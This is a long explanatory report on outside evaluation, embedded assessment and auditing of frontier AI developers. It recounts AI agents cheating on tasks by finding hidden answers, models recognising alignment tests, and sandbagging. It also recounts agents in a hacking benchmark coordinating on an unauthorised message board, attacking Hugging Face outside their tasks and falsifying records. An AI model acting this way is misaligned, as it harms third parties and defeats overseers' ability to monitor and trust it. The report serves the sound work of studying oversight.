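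METR's main measurement also failed. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for instance by finding hidden answers instead of solving the problem. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

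| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged, mainly from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion was reasonable, but it rested partly on the developer's own numbers, which an outside evaluation is supposed to check.

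### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated the earlier GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks it completed successfully. A model can also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and a company might then release a more dangerous model than it realises.

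A different weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. The good result is therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do if it thought the threat was real.

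Tests provide less evidence about a model's behaviour when the model recognises them as tests. For a rough estimate, suppose a model passes 1,000 behaviour tests but recognises 52% of them, and would have behaved well in those regardless. Only the other 480 tests are informative, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3% to about 0.6%. The true bound could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

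Evaluators can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning and compare the results with logs of real work, but none of these methods is a complete solution. Reasoning is less informative if training has taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it, and METR gave OpenAI credit for avoiding training against the chain of thought. Detectors that read a model's internal signals may eventually help, but those Goyal and colleagues tested were unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

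GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI caught the misbehaviour and told METR. METR found this reassuring because it thought worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. An outsider who sees only test results can't distinguish a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour from one that is actually safer. METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations do not provide.

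## Evaluators working inside the company

An embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work at the company itself, can provide that kind of access. The evaluators usually sit in the company's offices and can use its internal systems, read its documents and question its staff much as an employee could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with inspection in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Because they come in every day, they can see how the plant runs when nobody has prepared for a visit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal banking regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

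Evaluators embedded in an AI company have access similar to that of nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, but much less authority. Inspectors and examiners work for the government, and a plant or bank cannot send them away. An AI company chooses its own evaluators, negotiates what they may see and can decide not to invite them back. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined, while an AI evaluator has to wait only if a contract requires it.

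Evaluators working on site can find faults in the live system that may be missing from a copy made for outsiders. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. On-site work is also somewhat more secure, because the company can show evaluators sensitive material on its own laptops instead of sending it over the internet.

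### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Using internal systems; talking to staff; reading documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
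| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have finished; continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms do the parties agree? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | All four, before work starts |
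| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing; the fact that they did an assessment; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; the government | The safety employee, then the board or a similar body |

Evaluators who examine monitoring can find out whether the company would notice an agent doing harm. Security controls limit what the agent can reach if nobody notices. Alignment tests check for signs that a model would attempt harm, and evaluators with inside access can run them on copies of the model saved during training. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators with only the finished model could not have seen that rise.

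Different sources of information are useful partly because evaluators can check them against one another. Staff may know about an undocumented gap, and a direct test can show that a document is wrong. But employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is present. Charnock and colleagues want companies to grant requests for relevant information by default and to tell the evaluator why if they refuse.

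A fixed visit is easy to plan, but it can end just as the evaluators are beginning to understand the systems. If the company chooses the time, it may invite them when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would prevent that, but the company may need time to vet the evaluators and arrange secure access. A permanent presence avoids these problems, but evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators or having colleagues outside the company review their findings. With rotation, however, each new team must learn the company's systems from the beginning. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept scheduled reviews with extra ones after important events.

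Companies have legal reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators in. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order a company to hand over an embedded evaluator's notes. As long as assessments are voluntary, only companies that agree to them take on this risk. Evaluators need legal protection too, so Charnock and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

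The escalation process is the weakest part of the scheme. Evaluators would take an unresolved problem to the board, or to a similar body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would report to a government only later, as assessments mature, because companies might otherwise refuse to take part. But in the most serious disagreement, the company's leaders would probably already know of the danger and have decided to continue. The evaluators could then publish what the agreement allowed, or rely on whatever whistleblowing rights they had.

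### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI was a difficult early test of embedded assessment. In July 2026, the company ran a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires, so many agents had impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. They seem to have been trying to learn how the benchmark was scored, and they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

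OpenAI has reported that its monitoring of internal coding agents misses less than 0.1% of their traffic. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests involved in the attack. Outsiders could not have learned of this gap from OpenAI's figure, even if it was accurate, because it covered only the coding agents.

OpenAI disclosed a containment failure on July 21, ten days after the attack began. The public learned about the message board on August 5, when OpenAI described it at the Black Hat security conference. The full accounts came 46 days after the attack began, on August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outside investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

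OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, to investigate. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher did the work, which *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in detail. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to fix the problems.

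The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six, over three visits:

- **July 29 to 31:** They worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in.
- **August 5 and 6:** They returned to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments.
- **August 15 and 16:** OpenAI gave them a more complete set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first, after they had pointed out gaps.

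If the investigation had ended as planned, the evaluators would have seen less than a quarter of the roughly 1,300 transcripts behind their final report. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing the rest, but it was not obliged to.

Nobody could have read all this material in the time available, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

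The agents doing the analysis were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. About 5% of the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the analysis agents lying to them, but were not confident they would have detected a lie. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

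### What the investigators could establish

The investigation gives a fairly solid account of what the agents did. To check for missing data, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, but every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

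The investigators could not rule out more successful tampering. OpenAI had copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained control of one of the systems that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records in any important way, but they did not have the transcripts from that later break-in.

The investigators were less able to explain why the agents behaved as they did. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have encouraged them to follow each other's requests, but this was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like future investigators to be able to search training data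 for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. Until someone does this, it will be hard to know whether a company has fixed the cause or only blocked one route to the behaviour.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction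 decisions.

That admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows a possible drawback of voluntary access. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US, and wanted the law to grant those powers if companies would not agree to them. A legal right of access would remove the investigators' main reason to be gentle, because a company could not avoid the next investigation by not inviting them.

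### The promises of September 2026

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more than these short visits. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact some kinds of sensitive information, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

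Evaluators responded with conditions of their own. On September 18, a group of organisations that test AI published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers eventually signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI. Its conditions include:

- Evaluators have full editorial control over what they publish and disclose their conflicts of interest.
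- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, do no other significant business with them and offer no reward that depends on their findings.
- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

The letter also calls for broad access and protection against retaliation.

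These conditions would prevent a company from buying a favourable report outright, but some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that many of the forum's 12 members share donors, board members and former employers with one another and with the AI industry. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as one of its evaluators. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and a shared donor does not mean that a particular finding is wrong.

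Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a more damaging objection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that the forum's separate conflict-of-interest rules cannot stop a company from influencing an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. He adds that the rules overlook pending job offers. A waiting period like the one for bank examiners would deal with those, but the hope of another invitation is harder to remove while companies choose their own evaluators.

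### The dispute over editorial control

Within weeks, the companies and the evaluators were arguing about who would control the reports. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rival companies. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

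Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

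Anthropic's distinction could matter a great deal for its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic named Faculty in September but said the two were still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could block Faculty's reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". METR, which Anthropic already knew, published its autumn study of the company under better terms.

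Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators expected more transparency in future.

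### What OpenAI agreed in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | Subject | Length or stage | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
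| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase; a broader study of monitoring is under discussion | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, with a longer study planned for 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Continuing collaboration | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

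This increases evaluators' access. Apollo will be able to examine unreleased models, copies saved during training, relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour. It will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing specific claims because evaluators can confirm or refute them, but they may miss a danger that nobody thought to make a claim about.

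Apollo's terms are also better than those for the earlier monitoring study. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off, for example, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

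Even with these arrangements, evaluators have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. That could deter the employees who have the most to tell. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Three safety researchers it had recently dismissed thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise.

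The agreements also leave out important subjects. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assignment is narrower than METR's proposal on alignment. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it looks more like technical help for OpenAI than oversight of it.

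### When a finding is also a trade secret

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a company may protect some secrets, and the evaluators and companies agree in their statements of principle that it should not suppress bad news. But the same fact can be both a legitimate secret and bad news. Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that a new training method makes a company's models improve twice as fast, but also makes their written reasoning a less reliable guide to what they are doing. The public would need to know this to judge the risk. Competitors would value the method, and even hearing that it existed might help them find it.

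Amodei's rule does not settle such a case. The company could truthfully give commercial sensitivity as its reason for removing the finding, and nobody could prove that it also wanted to avoid criticism. A rule about the company's motives works only when the company has no legitimate reason to keep the information secret.

Separating the conclusion from the evidence helps more. The evaluator could report that progress had roughly doubled and that monitoring had become less reliable, without describing the method. In its autumn study, METR similarly published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

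This solution fails when the conclusion itself is secret. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in a model used only inside the company, it could not publish that result. In such cases it matters who makes the final decision.

| Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators | It can suppress criticism |
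| The evaluator | The full editorial control that the open letter demands | It may reveal a secret without realising its value |
| The company redacts and the evaluator explains the effect | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI | Readers cannot check the missing evidence |
| A neutral expert | None of the agreements described here | Both sides must trust the expert |
| A government body | Charnock and colleagues' proposal for serious, unresolved cases | It needs expertise and good security, and may also keep the finding secret |

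A combination seems better than any one of these. The company could propose narrow redactions, the evaluator could have the final say over its conclusions, and a neutral expert or government body could read the unredacted report and settle disagreements. The company would no longer decide for itself what stays secret, and only a few more people would learn its secrets. Unless a law required this arrangement, the company would still have to agree to it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that insists on an outside judge may lose the work to a competitor.

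## Internal controls, boards and audits

Embedded evaluators see only part of a company, and most leave after a few weeks or months. Somebody also has to make sure the company's precautions work every day. Banks and listed companies divide that job among staff, directors and outside auditors. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised a similar arrangement.

### How an audit differs from an evaluation

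An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against a standard. An evaluator might test how well a model can hack. An auditor would find out whether the company ran the hacking tests its framework requires, whether anyone with authority read the results, and whether the version that passed is the one staff now use. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should examine a company's models, software, computing hardware and decision-making together.

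An auditor who examines only one system or safeguard can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risks. A company may run a safe public chatbot alongside a much riskier internal agent, or loosen a filter the week after the auditor tested it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards, so an audit of ChatGPT would have revealed little about it. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may carry it out in small, harmless-looking steps when it works as an agent.

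### Four layers borrowed from finance

In a bank, the staff who make loans follow limits and keep records. An internal audit team, which makes no loans, checks that they do. An outside accounting firm examines the accounts, and a committee of directors who don't work for the bank hears from both. The committee matters most when the chief executive is at fault, because the chief executive could otherwise tell the internal auditors to stop investigating.

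The White House accord of September 29 has the same four layers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

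| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that models do not hack other systems | Announce a timetable by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
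| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the board committees could hold their first meetings without an audit to discuss.

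The wording is loose in other ways. An auditor would assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. If a company intended to monitor only one agent in a hundred, a system that did so would pass. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" may also let a company keep its promise with a narrow test of one model. OpenAI already counts its agreements with four outside assessors towards the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although none of them will examine all of its controls.

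The National Law Review notes that the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods. Companies need not publish audit results, no agency supervises them, and a board committee that hears of a serious problem has no set duty to stop anything. The accord leaves room for laws to require the same steps later. Its main achievement so far is getting six companies with very different safety practices to accept that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

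### OpenAI's reviews and its safety committee

OpenAI tightened its internal rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Employees may then use it for practical work, and finally the company may release it. The model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before release.

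OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case for giving staff a new coding agent, the company might claim that the agent rarely attempts anything harmful, that its sandbox would stop most attempts, and that monitors would catch the rest in time for someone to step in. It would support these claims with test results, trial attacks on the sandbox and records of response times. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim, which is hard to do with a general assurance that the model is safe.

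The reviewer also has to ask whether the safeguards could fail together. Suppose that 1 harmful attempt in 100 gets out of the sandbox and the monitors miss 1 in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, only 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if agents tend to escape from the environments that nobody is monitoring, as many as 1 in 100 could. Something similar happened in July, when the agents escaped from hacking tests on which OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors.

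These rules can delay a product. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because meeting its safety standards required more time. Whether the rules would hold in a dispute depends on who can overrule whom.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they ensured that the committee could demand extra safeguards or halt a release. They also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making decisions about safety and security.

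The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, finds this encouraging but doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. The members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff. In September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly the same people would be on both sides of any dispute between the two.

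The July attack raises a more specific doubt about whether the committee hears of the decisions it could overrule. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the hacking test but advised that the company did not have to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The company has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this.

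The extent of the committee's power is also unclear, because OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision. The power to halt a release would not have prevented an attack by models in testing. Under the November rules, the advisory group and the committee "may" become involved when a model is ready to move to the next stage, so a model could move forward without either of them examining the decision.

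Even a clear legal power can fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on a less direct check, its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees elect a majority of the company's directors but may not directly hold its stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. A rise in the share price therefore gives them no direct reward. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders would have almost no control, which protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases but leaves the founders accountable to few people.

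The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive, by which time the model might well have been released. The trustees can also request outside reviews of risk reports, but they did not request one for the report that disclosed the disabled bioweapon filters. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

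OpenAI's committee can act on a particular release, while Anthropic's trustees can change the people in charge. The trustees seem more independent because they are not also company directors. Neither body is likely to learn of a problem that management has missed or withheld unless someone else reports it, so both depend on the quality of the company's audits.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can be a three-week review of one model or the work of a permanent team with access to everything. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit and what the auditors had to take on trust. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

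| Level | Time and access | What the auditors take on trust | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and incidents, and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
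| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Permanent; records that reveal tampering, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption | Possibly late 2027 |

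The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend only 1% of it on a $5 million audit. Technical readiness and the risk to secrets are harder problems than cost.

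The levels are easiest to compare using a real claim. OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models examine its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

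At level 1, auditors could read about this system, question the people who run it and make a test agent misbehave to see whether that sets off an alarm. They could conclude that they had found no gap in the part they examined. But OpenAI would have supplied the list of deployments, and the auditors would not notice if one was missing. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit.

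At level 2, auditors could pick deployments from the records of computing use and look for each one in the monitoring logs. Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 internal deployments and failed to monitor 40. A random sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40. If OpenAI had missed only two, the chance would be about 10%. The auditors could therefore detect general sloppiness, but probably not a rare exception or a deployment that somebody had kept out of the records.

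Auditors at level 3 could compare all of OpenAI's computing work with the monitoring logs instead of checking a sample. If the chips did 10 million hours of internal work in a month and the auditors could account for only 9.9 million, they would ask about the other 100,000. They could conclude that OpenAI monitored every significant deployment, and they would find out quickly if the company stopped doing so. They would still have to trust that nobody had corrupted the records.

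Level 4 is for people who think the company might try to deceive its auditors. The auditors would use evidence from the hardware itself, records that nobody can alter without leaving traces, and short-notice inspections. They could confirm the claim with this evidence even if the company tried hard to mislead them. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

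Because OpenAI's claim covers "all" such deployments, only level 3 and 4 audits could come close to confirming it. A lower-level audit could still disprove it by finding one exception. METR and Redwood needed only three weeks to find flaws in an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring. Problems found by a level 1 audit therefore deserve to be taken seriously, but a claim that passes one is only provisionally supported.

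### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's law on frontier AI, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law with such a requirement. The EU's Code of Practice already requires outside evaluations, but it exempts developers that cannot find a qualified assessor.

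A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who makes decisions and how staff respond to incidents. It is less suitable for models and their settings, which may change every week. For these, Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after major training runs, releases and incidents, along with continuous automated checks. They also think an audit's conclusion should lapse when the facts behind it change. Otherwise, an auditor's approval of a company's monitoring in January 2028 might seem to cover a model developed later.

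The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to hire staff and develop methods. It also means the first audits under the accord may set the pattern for the compulsory ones, including any flaws.

### When the company pays

AI companies will probably choose and pay their own auditors under the accord. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the example of Enron to warn of the risks. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

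Enron is a hard case for supporters of the accord because it had all four layers. It had internal controls, internal auditors, an audit committee of directors and an outside auditor, Andersen, that was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had also taken over much of the internal audit work, so one firm filled two of the layers. Andersen had professional licences, detailed accounting standards and a reputation to protect, but these were not enough. AI auditors have less to guide them than Andersen had, and the companies they examine are worth far more than Enron was.

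Accountants now have rules that limit their dependence on one client. Under some of them, a client counts as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a firm that audited all six signatories, charged them equally and had no other clients would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need other customers to stay under the limit, and if it found them through consulting, it might create the conflict of interest that ruined Andersen. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a strict boundary between auditing and other services. That boundary would matter for Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, if its owner, Accenture, also did consulting work for Anthropic.

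Pooled funding would go further, with developers paying a levy into a fund that pays the auditors. A levy of just 0.1% would raise $10 million from a company with $10 billion in revenue, several times the estimated cost of a level 2 audit. But somebody other than the company must also choose the auditor, because even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, needs their cooperation for future work.

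Insurers could pay for audits instead, and they would want accurate reports because they have to pay for accidents. Koivula and Tlaie describe a German precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. Insurance works well for boilers because they fail often enough for insurers to estimate the cost. Some insurers are already trying to exclude harm from AI, and no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes, so insurance is a better way to pay for audits of ordinary risks than of catastrophic ones.

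Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these alternatives works. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, when the six companies have promised to hire auditors in the usual way.

### Too few auditors and no common standard

Demand for AI auditors has grown faster than supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety at the end of 2025. METR had 21 to 50 and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Politics may narrow the choice of auditors further. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators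 for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

Large accounting and security firms could supply people quickly, specialists could lead the technical work, and academics could help. Small auditors would need similar protection from lawsuits to embedded evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues warn that making it too broad could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

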